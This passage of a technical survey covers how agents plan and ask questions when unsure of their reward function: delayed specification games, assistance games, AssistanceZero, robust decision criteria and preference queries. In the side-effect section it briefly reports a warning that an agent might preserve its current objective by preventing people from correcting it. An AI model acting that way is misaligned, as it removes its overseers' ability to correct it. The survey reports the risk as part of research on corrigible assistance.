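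Including the agent's belief in the state turns the problem back into an MDP, but a much larger one. With two candidate objectives, the belief can be any number from 0 to 1, and each further candidate adds a dimension. If the agent can receive any of ten signals at each step, 20 steps can produce 10²⁰ sequences of evidence, and the agent may need a plan for each. Solving POMDPs is PSPACE-hard in general, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP.

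These are worst cases. Some kinds of learning about an objective have enough structure to make planning easy.

### Keeping options open until the objective arrives

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) analyses one such case, the delayed specification game. The agent starts with a belief over reward functions and learns nothing more about the true one until a random time, when a person tells it which one it is. From then on it follows the best policy for that function. An Uber driver between fares is in this position, and does well to wait within easy reach of many likely customers. Restaurant cooks are in the same position before the first order, and do well to prepare ingredients that many dishes share.

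What remains is to decide how to act before time t. Their Theorem 2.7, leaving out a constant factor, gives the expected return as the expected value of

R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γ^(t−1) R̄(s_(t−1)) + γ^t Σᵢ b(i) V*(sₜ, Rᵢ).

Until the agent learns its true objective, it collects the mean reward. When it does learn it, its prospects depend on how well it can pursue each candidate objective from the state it has reached. The agent should therefore balance mean reward now against its ability to pursue many candidates later. Only the mean reward matters if the agent is unlikely to learn its objective for a very long time, and only that ability matters if the mean reward is the same in every state.

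In the A/B/C problem, suppose the agent can take an action that earns 1 immediately but permanently removes option B. The owner will then reveal the objective with probability p before the agent has to choose.

- If the agent keeps all three options, it expects 10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 7p.
- If it takes the 1, it can still get 10 when the first candidate is true, but only 3 from C when the second is. On average that is 6.5 if the owner speaks and 3 if not, so with the extra 1 it expects 4 + 3.5p.

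Keeping B is better when p is above 2/7, or about 29%. An agent that goes by today's average always takes the 1, because C is still available afterwards.

If the truth has the same probability p of arriving at every step, Theorem 2.9 shows that the best behaviour before it arrives solves an ordinary MDP. Its reward function is

R′(s) = (1 − p) R̄(s) + p Σᵢ b(i) V*(s, Rᵢ),

and its discount factor is (1 − p)γ. The extra discounting reflects the chance that the truth has already arrived and the agent has changed course. The second term of R′ credits each state with how well the agent could do if it learned the truth there. To compute it, the agent solves one MDP per candidate and then one more, with no search over beliefs.

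Turner and colleagues used the same idea to measure side effects in two small gridworlds. An agent on its way to a goal could push a crate irreversibly into a corner in one, and bump into a pacing human in the other. They compared an agent that pursued only the goal with one trained by attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method that penalises actions for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of random reward functions. They scored each agent by adding its return over the first ten steps to the best return it could still get if it then learned the true objective.

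On 1,000 randomly generated objectives, the AUP agent scored higher 78% of the time in the crate world but only 49% of the time in the other. The team could not explain the difference. When the objective rewarded the goal and penalised the side effect, AUP led by 472 and 495 points in the two worlds. It trailed by only 2 and 20 points on the opposite objective, so it had kept the ability to pursue either objective. The large leads are weak evidence because Turner had designed AUP to pass tests like these. The paper also does not derive AUP as a solution to the game.

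The theorems assume that the agent's actions don't affect when it learns its true objective. Turner and colleagues warn that in a shared environment, an agent might protect its ability to pursue its current objective by preventing people from correcting it.

### Acting while an answer is pending

In a delayed specification game the agent cannot ask for anything, but Cohn and colleagues let the agent choose a question for its operator. The operator may be busy, so the answer can take several steps, and the agent needs a "transient policy" to follow while it waits. The best question depends on where the agent will be when the answer arrives, and the best transient policy depends on the question, so the agent has to choose both together.

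The value of a question q combined with a transient policy π has three parts:

- minus the query cost of q;
- the expected mean reward, under the present belief, until the answer arrives;
- the expected discounted value of the state the agent is in at that point, if it then follows the best policy for its updated belief.

For each question, the JQTP algorithm works out the beliefs that the possible answers would produce. For every state the agent could be in when the answer arrives, it finds the best return under each of those beliefs and averages these returns by the probability of each answer. That average becomes the final reward for being in that state, so finding the transient policy is an ordinary planning problem. JQTP then picks the question and transient policy with the highest total. It is myopic because it values each question as though no other could follow.

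One test of JQTP used a simulated task in which an agent configures a machine for a user. The machine had three components with three possible types each, and the agent could not change a type once it had assigned it. Selecting and assigning took at least six steps in total, and each step before completion carried a penalty of 0.2. The agent had ten equally likely candidate reward functions. At the start, it could ask one question without penalty about which type the user would choose for a component, and the correct answer arrived two steps later.

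JQTP did best on average over 180 trials, asking about a component it was unsure of while configuring one it was surer about. The second-best agent kept to its original plan and asked whichever question helped that plan most. It sometimes had to pass over a better question because it would have assigned the component before the answer came. The third-best agent asked nothing. The worst agent asked the best question and then did nothing until the answer arrived, and the two idle steps reduced its reward by more than the answer increased it. With a smaller step penalty, less discounting or larger differences between component types, waiting might have been worthwhile.

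JQTP has to evaluate every belief that an answer could produce, which meant 382 beliefs in the experiment. Grouping beliefs with similar mean reward functions into 20 clusters gave nearly the same performance with about 30% of the computation. This worked well partly because only ten of the beliefs were distinct.

Cohn and colleagues justify the clustering with a theorem that is false as printed. It compares the averages of the best returns under each candidate, which can differ even when two beliefs have the same mean reward function. In the A/B/C example, a belief split evenly between the two candidates has the same mean reward function as a belief that is certain of that mean, but an agent that learns the truth can expect a return of 10 under the first belief and 3 under the second. The algorithm only requires that the best returns under two similar mean reward functions be close, which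 is true.

### From assistance games to POMDPs

People also reveal what they want through their ordinary behaviour, without being asked. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not know at first what it is. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

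If the human follows a fixed policy, the robot's side of the game is a POMDP. Write θ for the parameters of the true reward function and π_H(a | s, θ) for the probability that a human with that objective takes action a in state s. The robot can treat the human as part of the environment. The hidden part of the state is θ, and the human's next action is a random event whose probabilities depend on θ. After seeing the action, the robot updates its belief:

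b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) π_H(a | s, θ).

The human's policy therefore plays the same role as the likelihoods of answers to a question. A delayed specification game is the special case in which the human's actions give no information about the objective until one action reveals it completely.

The problem changes if the human also adapts. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises that the robot's next belief depends on the human's whole policy as well as on the action it sees. If someone would point at the red mug whichever mug they wanted, the robot learns nothing about which mug they want when they point at it. A human who knows this can choose actions based on what the robot will learn from them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that teaching by the human and learning by the assistant can emerge as optimal play even when neither is an explicit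 goal.

Finding the best pair of policies is hard even in a simplified version of the game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated rounds in which the human sees a hidden state of the world and the assistant sees only the human's actions. It gives both players efficient algorithms. With these, their average reward per round approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policies would earn. The paper proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

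### Why merge learning with acting?

A designer could avoid much of this difficulty by building one module that works out what the person wants and another that acts on the result. Shah and colleagues argued against this separation in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), and Shah explained their reasons on the podcast TalkRL. In one of their examples, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and cannot be reached. It does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot should make the crust, wait for Alice to get home, ask which filling she wants and then finish the pie. A two-module system cannot form this plan, because its acting module cannot ask her and does not expect to learn anything more.

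Merging the modules also helps the robot avoid pointless questions, because a system can tell which questions matter to its plans only if it knows what those plans are likely to be. A module whose only task is to learn the reward function might ask Alice where she would want to hide if aliens invaded. Her answer would reveal part of what she wants, but it would almost certainly never affect what the robot does.

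Shah and colleagues also show that the separation does no harm if all communication happens in a first phase and all other action in a second. The assistance game is then equivalent to ordinary reward learning, because the agent's belief is final by the second phase and it needs only the mean reward function to plan.

### AssistanceZero

Early experiments with assistance games had about ten possible objectives and small two-dimensional worlds. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct change to a block earns one point and each incorrect change loses one, whoever makes it.

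They first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error without planning ahead. The assistant it trained learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, the assistant could not yet tell what the person wanted, so most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and the clearest signal in the rewards favored leaving blocks alone. PPO had to learn to infer the goal and to act on that inference at the same time, from very noisy feedback.

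AssistanceZero separates these tasks during training but combines them when it plans. It extends AlphaZero, the system that reached superhuman play in Go and chess. A neural network takes the history as input and produces four outputs: a distribution over the assistant's next actions, an estimate of future return, and predictions of the goal and the human's next action. The goal prediction gives a probability for each block type at each location, which approximates a belief over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. A tree search then simulates possible sequences of actions, using the two predictions to estimate the rewards and human actions that the assistant cannot know.

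The team tested the assistants on houses they had not seen in training, with a simulated human that imitated recorded players:

| Assistant | Goal completed | Actions by simulated human | Share of goal built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | n/a |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well with its tree search switched off after training, so its lead over PPO did not come from extra computation during use.

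The simulated human matters because it determines how the assistant interprets what people do. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions. Those trained only to maximise reward were far too good at building, with one finishing 97% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Those trained only to imitate people were too slow, finishing 13% to 18%. The most useful versions combined imitation with search, and the one the team chose finished 44%. With this simulated human, AssistanceZero saved about 65 actions per house, while an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, much as developers fine-tune chatbots on example replies, saved about four.

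Real players then built the same house alone and with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Players were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed others that were wrong in the same way.

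These results show that an assistant can learn a complex objective while acting on it. The assistant could only move, place blocks, break them or do nothing, so the experiments did not test whether it can choose good questions. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a version for language models that treats every chat message as an action, which would give the assistant a reason to ask for clarification when a task is unclear.

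## What if the agent is not trying to do best on average?

Every agent described so far ranks policies by their average return across the candidates. An average lets a large gain under one candidate offset a heavy loss under another, which not everyone will accept. Some designers also have only a list of objectives they cannot rule out, with no belief to use for averaging. The mean reward function is not enough in these cases, because the criteria for them depend on the whole belief, or at least the full set of candidates.

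The difference is easier to see if we lower C's payoff in the running example from 3 to 1. The last row is for an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B.

| Option | First candidate true | Second candidate true | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −6 | 2 | −6 | 16 |
| B | −6 | 10 | 2 | −6 | 16 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Coin flip | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

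An agent that maximises the average now takes A or B, but one that cares about its worst case or its largest regret, and must pick one option outright, still takes C.

### Worst case and minimax regret

Write G(π, i) again for the expected return of policy π if candidate i is true. The worst-case criterion, or maximin, picks the policy that achieves

max over π of minᵢ G(π, i).

This rule uses no probabilities, and it suits someone who needs a guaranteed minimum whatever the objective turns out to be. Its weakness is that a single candidate under which every option does badly can determine the choice. Suppose there is also a third candidate, under which A returns −19 and B and C return −20. The agent will now choose A because it does one point better under that candidate. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of a robot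 that never crosses an unfamiliar patch of red flooring because it could be lava.

Minimax regret compares each policy with the best that anyone could have done. With V*(i) as the highest return possible under candidate i, it picks the policy that achieves

min over π of maxᵢ [ V*(i) − G(π, i) ].

Under the third candidate, every option has a regret of at most 1, so that candidate doesn't affect the decision and the agent chooses C again. This criterion suits someone who wants to know how far from ideal the result could be. If the chosen policy's largest regret is 9, no other policy would have beaten it by more than 9, whichever candidate is true.

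Oddly, minimax regret can make the choice between two options depend on a third that the agent doesn't take. Removing B from the original table lowers the best return under the second candidate from 10 to 1. A's largest regret then drops from 16 to 7 while C's stays at 9, so the agent switches from C to A. Leonard Savage suggested the criterion but did not endorse it.

### Percentiles and tail averages

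Both of those criteria ignore how likely each candidate is. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied criteria that use the belief but are more cautious than the average. The agent chooses a policy π and a number y to

maximise y, subject to P( G(π, i) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − ε.

With ε at 10%, y is the highest level that the policy's expected return has at least a 90% chance of reaching. Someone who has to promise a level of performance before deployment would want this number. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that setting ε to 0 gives the worst case and 0.5 gives the median.

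Finding the best policy for a percentile is NP-hard in general, even when only the rewards are uncertain. It becomes tractable if the belief over reward functions is Gaussian. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, restate Delage and Mannor's solution for this case. In the notation used earlier, where w(π) lists a policy's expected discounted visits, the agent maximises

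w(π) · E[R] − z √( w(π)ᵀ Σ w(π) ).

The first term is the return under the mean reward function. The second subtracts z standard deviations of the return, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards and z is about 1.28 for 90% confidence. An agent that keeps only the mean reward function cannot compute the second term.

A percentile takes no account of how bad the excluded cases are. Suppose the agent is 95% confident in the first candidate. At the 90% level A scores 10, and it would still score 10 if its −6 were −6,000. Brown and colleagues therefore prefer the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst part of the belief. For a confidence level α, the worst part has probability 1 − α, and

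CVaR = max over σ of [ σ − E[ max(0, σ − G(π, i)) ] / (1 − α) ].

With α at 0.9, the worst tenth of the agent's belief about option A is split equally between values of −6 and 10, so A scores 2 and still beats C. If the −6 were −6,000, A would score −2,995 and the agent would choose C. Brown and colleagues maximise a weighted mix, λ times the average plus (1 − λ) times the CVaR. They show that a linear program can find the best policy in polynomial time. They would put most of the weight on the CVaR for a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object in the road, and less for a robot that vacuums office carpets. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to reinforcement learning, with a belief learned from people's preferences between demonstrations.

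Ruan and colleagues defend the percentile, arguing that it is easier to estimate. They simulated a choice between two actions, one better by a fixed amount, with 1,000 sampled rewards for each. When the rewards had fat tails, a decision-maker who compared percentiles found the better action much more often than one who compared tail averages. A tail average depends on the rarest samples, which are also the least reliable, but a designer worried about rare disasters still has to estimate them.

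In *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, Chen and Bowling place all these criteria except minimax regret in one family, whose members differ in how they weight the percentiles of return. They also describe a tractable subfamily, in which the agent samples N possible models, an adversary picks the k on which the agent's policy does worst, and chance selects one of those k. When k and N are both 1, the agent maximises the average. Raising N alone moves the objective towards the worst case, and raising both in proportion moves it towards a tail average. *Learning to be cautious* combines this method with an ensemble of neural networks, whose disagreements represent uncertainty about rewards. The resulting agents behave cautiously in tasks that include a simple driving simulation.

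### When it helps to randomise

In the table, the coin flip between A and B beats C on both worst case and largest regret, even though A and B are each worse than C on both measures. A does well under the first candidate and badly under the second, and B does the opposite, so mixing them evens out the expected return across candidates.

An agent that maximises average return can't gain by randomising among policies, because the average return of a mixture is a weighted average of its policies' returns and so is never higher than the best of them. Randomising can help a robust planner, which maximises worst-case return, because a mixture's worst case can be better than that of every policy in it, provided those policies do badly under different candidate objectives.

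In Brown and colleagues' factory example, a robust planner uses this. The factory has many machines with parts that are expensive to replace. Leaving an ageing machine alone is cheap on average but carries a growing risk of a very high cost. The policy with the best average never replaces anything. The policy with the best CVaR at α = 0.99 always replaces parts in the oldest of four stages and does so with some probability in the two stages before it. With many machines, this amounts to servicing a fraction of them.

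The benefit of flipping a coin between A and B exists only before the coin lands, because the value of 2 is an average over the toss and the agent still ends up with −6 half the time. An agent that cannot accept −6 should therefore take C. The coin also has to be independent of the true objective, because an adversary who could choose the candidate objective after seeing the toss would leave the agent with −6 every time.

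### Expected regret is not minimax regret

"Minimising regret" can mean two things. Minimising *expected* regret is equivalent to maximising the average return, so an agent with this goal takes A or B. An agent that minimises its *largest* regret takes C, or the coin flip if it can randomise.

The mean reward function is enough to find the policy with the lowest expected regret, but not to calculate that regret. Kosoy explains that using the mean changes the benchmark. True regret compares the agent with one that knows everything from the start. With the mean reward, the benchmark agent still knows how the world will respond to its actions, but must score the results as if it did not know the objective.

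### Valuing a question without a belief

An agent with no belief can't average over the answers it might hear, so it needs another way to value a question. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, value a question by the reduction in minimax regret. A truthful answer can't raise minimax regret, because it leaves an adversary fewer candidates to choose from. In the table, learning the true candidate reduces minimax regret from 9 to 0, or from 8 to 0 for an agent that can toss a coin.

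The agent still has to score a question before it hears the reply. Scoring each question by its least helpful answer is consistent with the criterion but works badly, because often every available question has some answer that would not help, and then no question seems worth asking. In simulated auctions for three goods, agents that used this rule stopped after at most five questions, with an average minimax regret of 0.8 with utilities between 0 and 1.

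Weighting the answers by rough probabilities worked much better. Minimax regret fell below 0.1 within 20 questions, and true regret was close to zero by then. The probabilities only guide the choice of questions, so inaccurate probabilities may make the agent ask more questions, but the bound on its regret still holds.

### Regret-based elicitation in an MDP

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied the same idea to sequential decisions. Their agent starts with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. It then asks bound queries, such as whether a particular reward is at least 5. The person can treat this as a choice between an outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, so they never have to name a number. The agent repeats three steps:

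1. It finds the policy with the smallest largest regret. A planner proposes a policy, and an adversary replies with the reward function within the bounds, and the policy for it, that make the planner's regret greatest. The planner then has to allow for that reply as well, and the two continue until the adversary can find nothing worse.
2. It multiplies the gap between each reward's bounds by how often the planner's or the adversary's policy would collect that reward, using whichever is larger. It asks about the reward with the highest product, at the midpoint of the gap, so that either answer halves it.
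3. It stops if the largest regret is now acceptable.

A reward that neither policy collects can't affect the regret, so the agent doesn't ask about it. Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, the agent had a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 queries, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. By the end, the total width of the bounds was still 67.8% of its initial value. A method that always halved the widest gap reduced the total to 15.6%, which revealed more about the person's objective, but its regret fell more slowly.

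In a second test, the agent allocated computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. With regret-based questions, regret was almost zero after 200 queries, which covered about 12% of those combinations. When the planner used the worst case to choose its policies and questions, its queries covered 68% of them. The regret-based questions also led to better worst-case returns, except at the very start.

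The simulated users in these tests never made mistakes. The agent treats every answer as a hard limit, so one wrong answer could exclude the true reward function and void the guarantee. Computing minimax regret is also NP-hard. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) speeds up the computation by storing policies that are optimal for at least one remaining candidate reward function and discarding each policy once answers rule out all the candidates for which it is optimal.

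### Interactive Value Iteration

In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (2013), Weng and Zanuttini give the agent even less information. It knows how the possible rewards rank, from r₁ (lowest) to r_k (highest), but not their values. The agent runs value iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly improves its estimate of what each action is worth. Because it can't add up rewards without knowing their values, it calculates how many of each reward to expect from an action.

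To compare two actions, the agent first checks whether the ranking alone decides between them. If not, it checks whether the same action is better under every reward function consistent with past answers. It asks a person only if both checks fail, for instance whether receiving r₁ and r₃ is at least as good as receiving r₂ twice. Each answer rules out some reward functions, so the agent may be able to make later comparisons without a query. Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of queries needed to find an optimal policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

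*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) describes three ways for the agent to ask fewer questions. The agent should put off its questions until it has considered every action, because if one action beats two others, it never needs to know which of those two is better. It should also begin with the questions whose answers would rule out the most, and tolerate small errors in early rounds.

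| Version | Queries, computing task | Queries, dementia-care task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 188.65 | 169.85 |
| Delayed questions | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| Delayed and prioritised | 86.9 | 77.85 |
| All three changes | 66.3 | 71.2 |

In the dementia-care task, the agent decides how strongly to prompt someone through an activity such as washing their hands. Gilbert and colleagues count the agent's queries but do not weigh the burden of each query against its benefit, so the agent keeps asking even when the two actions hardly differ. Its questions in practice would also be harder than the one in the r₁ and r₃ example, because the reward counts they compare are discounted averages and are rarely whole numbers.

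### Asking which side effects are allowed

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) considers an agent that knows its goal but not which side effects its user will accept. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route would dirty a clean carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and some of those also require moving a box that might hold something fragile. The robot changes nothing without permission, and it may interrupt the user once to ask about k features of the environment.

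The robot first finds every policy that would be best under some combination of permissions. Anything that none of these policies would change, such as a box out of the way, is not worth asking about. It then scores each possible query q by its maximum regret:

MR(q) = max over q′ and Φ of [ u(q′, Φ) − u(q, Φ) ].

Here Φ is the set of features the user would allow the robot to change, and u(q, Φ) is the best return the robot can safely get after asking q. The regret is the return the robot loses by asking q instead of a more useful query q′ of the same size, and the robot asks the query with the smallest regret. Asking about a box alone achieves nothing if the robot also needs permission to open the door, so the robot has to choose the features in a query together.

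Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm in 1,500 random grids with ten carpets each. It found queries as good as those from an exhaustive search, with much less computation. A greedy method did about as well when k was small but did worse when there were many possible combinations. A badly chosen query can make the robot slower but not less safe, since the robot still changes only what the user has allowed.

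### Why some agents refuse free information

The proof that free information cannot hurt applies to agents that maximise expected return. Lara Buchak argued in *Instrumental Rationality, Epistemic Rationality, and Evidence-Gathering* (2010) that agents who give extra weight to bad outcomes can rationally turn down free evidence. Using the tail average is one way to give bad outcomes extra weight.

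Suppose an agent maximises its average over the worst half of its belief, with C at 1 and no coin to toss. Its hesitant owner says "the first" 40% of the time when the first candidate is true and 10% of the time when the second is true, and otherwise shrugs.

- If the agent does not ask, A and B each score −6 and C scores 1, so it takes C.
- If it hears "the first", its belief in the first candidate rises to 80%. The worst half of that belief for A is a 20% chance of −6 and a 30% chance of 10, which averages 3.6, so it takes A.
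- If the owner shrugs, its belief in the first candidate falls to 40%. B scores −2.8 and A scores −6, so it takes C.

The agent can foresee all this before it asks. If the first candidate is true, asking will return 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 on average. If the second is true, it will return 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.3. The second candidate makes up the worst half of the agent's present belief, so asking scores 0.3 and not asking scores 1. The agent would give up as much as 0.7 to avoid hearing the answer, while an agent that maximises the average would give up as much as 2.4 to hear it. Letting the agent randomise does not remove the problem, because it then scores 2 without the answer and 1.2 with it.

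The agent worries that after hearing "the first", it will treat the second candidate as a small part of its worst half and take a risk that it would reject now.

Imprecise probabilities can have a similar effect. Suppose only A and C are available and the agent is exactly 50% confident in each candidate, so A is worth 2. The agent knows only that its owner is right between 40% and 90% of the time, and it picks the option with the best expected return under the least favourable of these probabilities. If the owner answers "the first", the agent's belief in the first candidate could be as low as 40%, which makes A worth only 0.4. If the owner answers "the second", that belief could be as low as 10%, which makes A worth −4.4. The agent therefore takes C, worth 1, after either answer, although it would have taken A, worth 2, without asking. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined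 when a decision-maker would pay to avoid free data in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008). Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016), describe a conflict between the appealing claims that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational and that rational agents may have imprecise beliefs.

One reply is that the agent should choose its whole plan before it asks, including what to do after each answer, and then keep to it. Ignoring the answer is one such plan, so the answer can no longer hurt, and it can help. In the hesitant-owner example, an agent that can randomise could commit to taking A after "the first", and after a shrug to taking A with probability one third and B otherwise. This plan returns 3.6 on average under either candidate, compared with 2 without the answer. But after a shrug, the agent will prefer an even coin flip to the plan it made. A designer can build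 in the commitment, but a person may have trouble keeping to it.

Others argue that the decision rule is at fault, since no rational agent would follow a rule that makes it pay to stay ignorant. In the imprecise example, a more permissive rule would allow any option that is best under at least one of the probabilities. Option A meets this condition after either answer, so the agent could stick with A, although after "the first" it could also switch to C.

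Buchak accepts that an agent may refuse evidence. Evidence can mislead, and an agent that cares especially about bad outcomes has a reason to avoid evidence that might lead it into one, even if the evidence would make its beliefs more accurate on average.

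## Which question about the objective is worth most?

An agent that maximises its average return has no reason to refuse a free answer, but it may get only one, because its operator may be busy or may tire of interruptions. Suppose the agent can ask a single question with k possible answers before it plans, and the person always answers truthfully. With k = 2, it could ask whether a particular reward is above 5, whether noise matters, or which of two plans the person prefers. The agent can't calculate the value of information for every such question, because there are infinitely many. But it loses nothing by considering only questions that ask the person to choose between plans, and there is a shortcut for finding the best of these.

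### Two ways to score a choice

In a decision query, the agent offers the person k courses of action it could take and asks which is best. The query's value depends on what the agent does with the answer.

One possibility is to treat the answer as evidence. The agent updates its belief and then picks the best policy of all, including policies it did not offer. If πⱼ is the best policy after answer j, the expected posterior utility (EPU) of a query q is

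EPU(q) = Σⱼ P(j) Σᵢ b(i | j) G(πⱼ, i).

EPU is the expected return from asking first, as in the proof of Good's theorem. The expected return from not asking is the same for every query, so the query with the highest EPU also has the highest value of information.

The other possibility is simply to carry out whatever the person picks. If candidate i is true, a truthful person picks the offered option with the highest return under i, so the expected utility of selection (EUS) is

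EUS(q) = Σᵢ b(i) [ max over π in q of G(π, i) ].

In the A/B/C example, with C's payoff back at 3, the two measures give different scores:

| Options offered | Pick if first candidate true | Pick if second candidate true | EUS | EPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | 10 | 10 |
| A and C | A | C | 6.5 | 10 |
| B and C | C | B | 6.5 | 10 |

If the agent offers A and C and carries out the person's pick, it gets 10 under the first candidate and 3 under the second. But if the person picks C, the agent learns that the second candidate is true, so it can do B instead and get 10. EPU is never lower than EUS, because an agent that updates its belief can still carry out the pick if nothing else is better.

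The pair with the highest EUS leaves out C, although C is the best single option. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives a similar example with four laptops. Half the customers are video editors who care only about speed, and half are travellers who care only about battery life. The two laptops with the highest average scores are both compromises, and showing only those gives an EUS of 0.6. Showing the fastest laptop and the one with the longest battery life gives an EUS of 1.

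### The best shortlist is also the best question

The agent should choose its question by EPU, but EPU takes more work to calculate than EUS because the agent has to find a new best policy after every possible answer. Calculating EUS requires only the returns of the options on offer. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) proves that a set of k options with the highest possible EUS also has the highest possible EPU, so the agent can choose the set by maximizing EUS instead. The converse is false, since offering A and C achieves the highest EPU but not the highest EUS.

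The proof takes any query q and builds a new one from the policies π₁, …, π_k that the agent would follow after each answer. Let P(j | i) be the probability of answer j if candidate i is true. By Bayes' rule, P(j) b(i | j) = b(i) P(j | i), so

EPU(q) = Σᵢ b(i) Σⱼ P(j | i) G(πⱼ, i) ≤ Σᵢ b(i) maxⱼ G(πⱼ, i).

The inequality holds because, for each candidate, the inner sum on the left is a weighted average of returns, which can't exceed the largest return. The right-hand side is the EUS of the new query. So for every query there is a set of options whose EUS is at least as high as that query's EPU. The highest EUS of any set is therefore at least as high as the EPU of every query, and the EPU of a set that attains it is at least as high as its EUS.

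Applying the construction to A and C keeps A, because A is best if the person picks A, and replaces C with B, because B is best if the person picks C. The new query offers A and B, and its EUS is 10.

With n options to choose from, scoring every possible set by EUS instead of EPU reduces the work by a factor of about n. The saving matters even more when the options form a continuum. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies how to find a good design when the only feedback is a person's choice among a few designs, such as two computer animations of fire. Scoring a pair by EPU would require a new search of the whole design space for each possible answer. The paper's method maximises EUS instead, using a result for pairs from *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) that the paper extends to larger sets. In tests with somewhat noisy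 answers and up to 150 comparisons of two designs, the method beat the other methods tested on all but one problem.

The theorem also means that, for an online shop, the same shortlist is best both for showing customers what they are likely to want and for learning about their tastes. When the agent offers such a shortlist, the option the person picks is also the best one after the agent updates on that choice, so the agent never has to overrule the person.

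Viappiani and Boutilier prove a parallel result for agents that have no belief and minimise their largest regret. Such an agent can score a shortlist by the largest regret that could remain after it carries out the pick. The score is 0 for A and B, and 7 for A and C. The shortlist with the lowest score is also a question that leaves the least regret after its least helpful answer.

### Why no other kind of question does better

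The proof holds for any original query with k possible answers, including a question about facts or feelings, not just a choice between options. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) use essentially this argument in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* to show that no k-answer question is worth more than the best decision query with k options.

For example, a housing assistant might ask whether a user would pay $200 more a month to live on a cul-de-sac, planning to recommend one flat if she says yes and another if she says no. The assistant would do at least as well to ask which of the two flats she prefers. Her answer would reflect the price, the cul-de-sac and everything else that differs between the flats.

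The same replacement helps with the cautious person, who said "the first" only when certain and whose answer was worth 3. The agent would follow A after one answer and B after the other, so it can ask the person to choose between A and B instead. A truthful choice is worth 7. If k is at least the number of candidates, the agent can learn all it needs by offering the best policy for each one.

The comparison assumes that the person can choose between the two plans as reliably as they can answer the question that this choice replaces, which may not be true. Someone may know for certain whether they own a car but struggle to compare two month-long travel plans. In the A/B/C problem, a choice between A and B that the person gets right 80% of the time is worth only 3.8, while a simple factual question that reliably revealed the true candidate would be worth 7. Cohn leaves open how well people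 would understand and answer decision queries.

The result also applies only to a single question. Cohn gives a counterexample with four options that could rank in any order. The agent can find the best option with two binary questions. It first asks whether the best option is among the first two or the last two, then asks which of the remaining pair is better. Two comparisons between individual options may not be enough. If the agent asks about options 1 and 2 and the person prefers 1, then 1, 3 and 4 could each still be the best, and one more comparison can't settle which is. For a sequence of questions, the agent may therefore need to ask which of several sets of options contains the best one.

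### Offering whole policies

In an MDP, the agent chooses among whole policies. Even with ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) policies that pick a fixed action in each state, and about 550 billion pairs of them. An agent could not score every pair in a problem of realistic size.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, build a query one policy at a time without listing the policies. The first is the best policy for the mean reward function. Each later addition is the policy π that raises EUS the most, which means maximising

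Σᵢ b(i) max( 0, G(π, i) − Bᵢ ),

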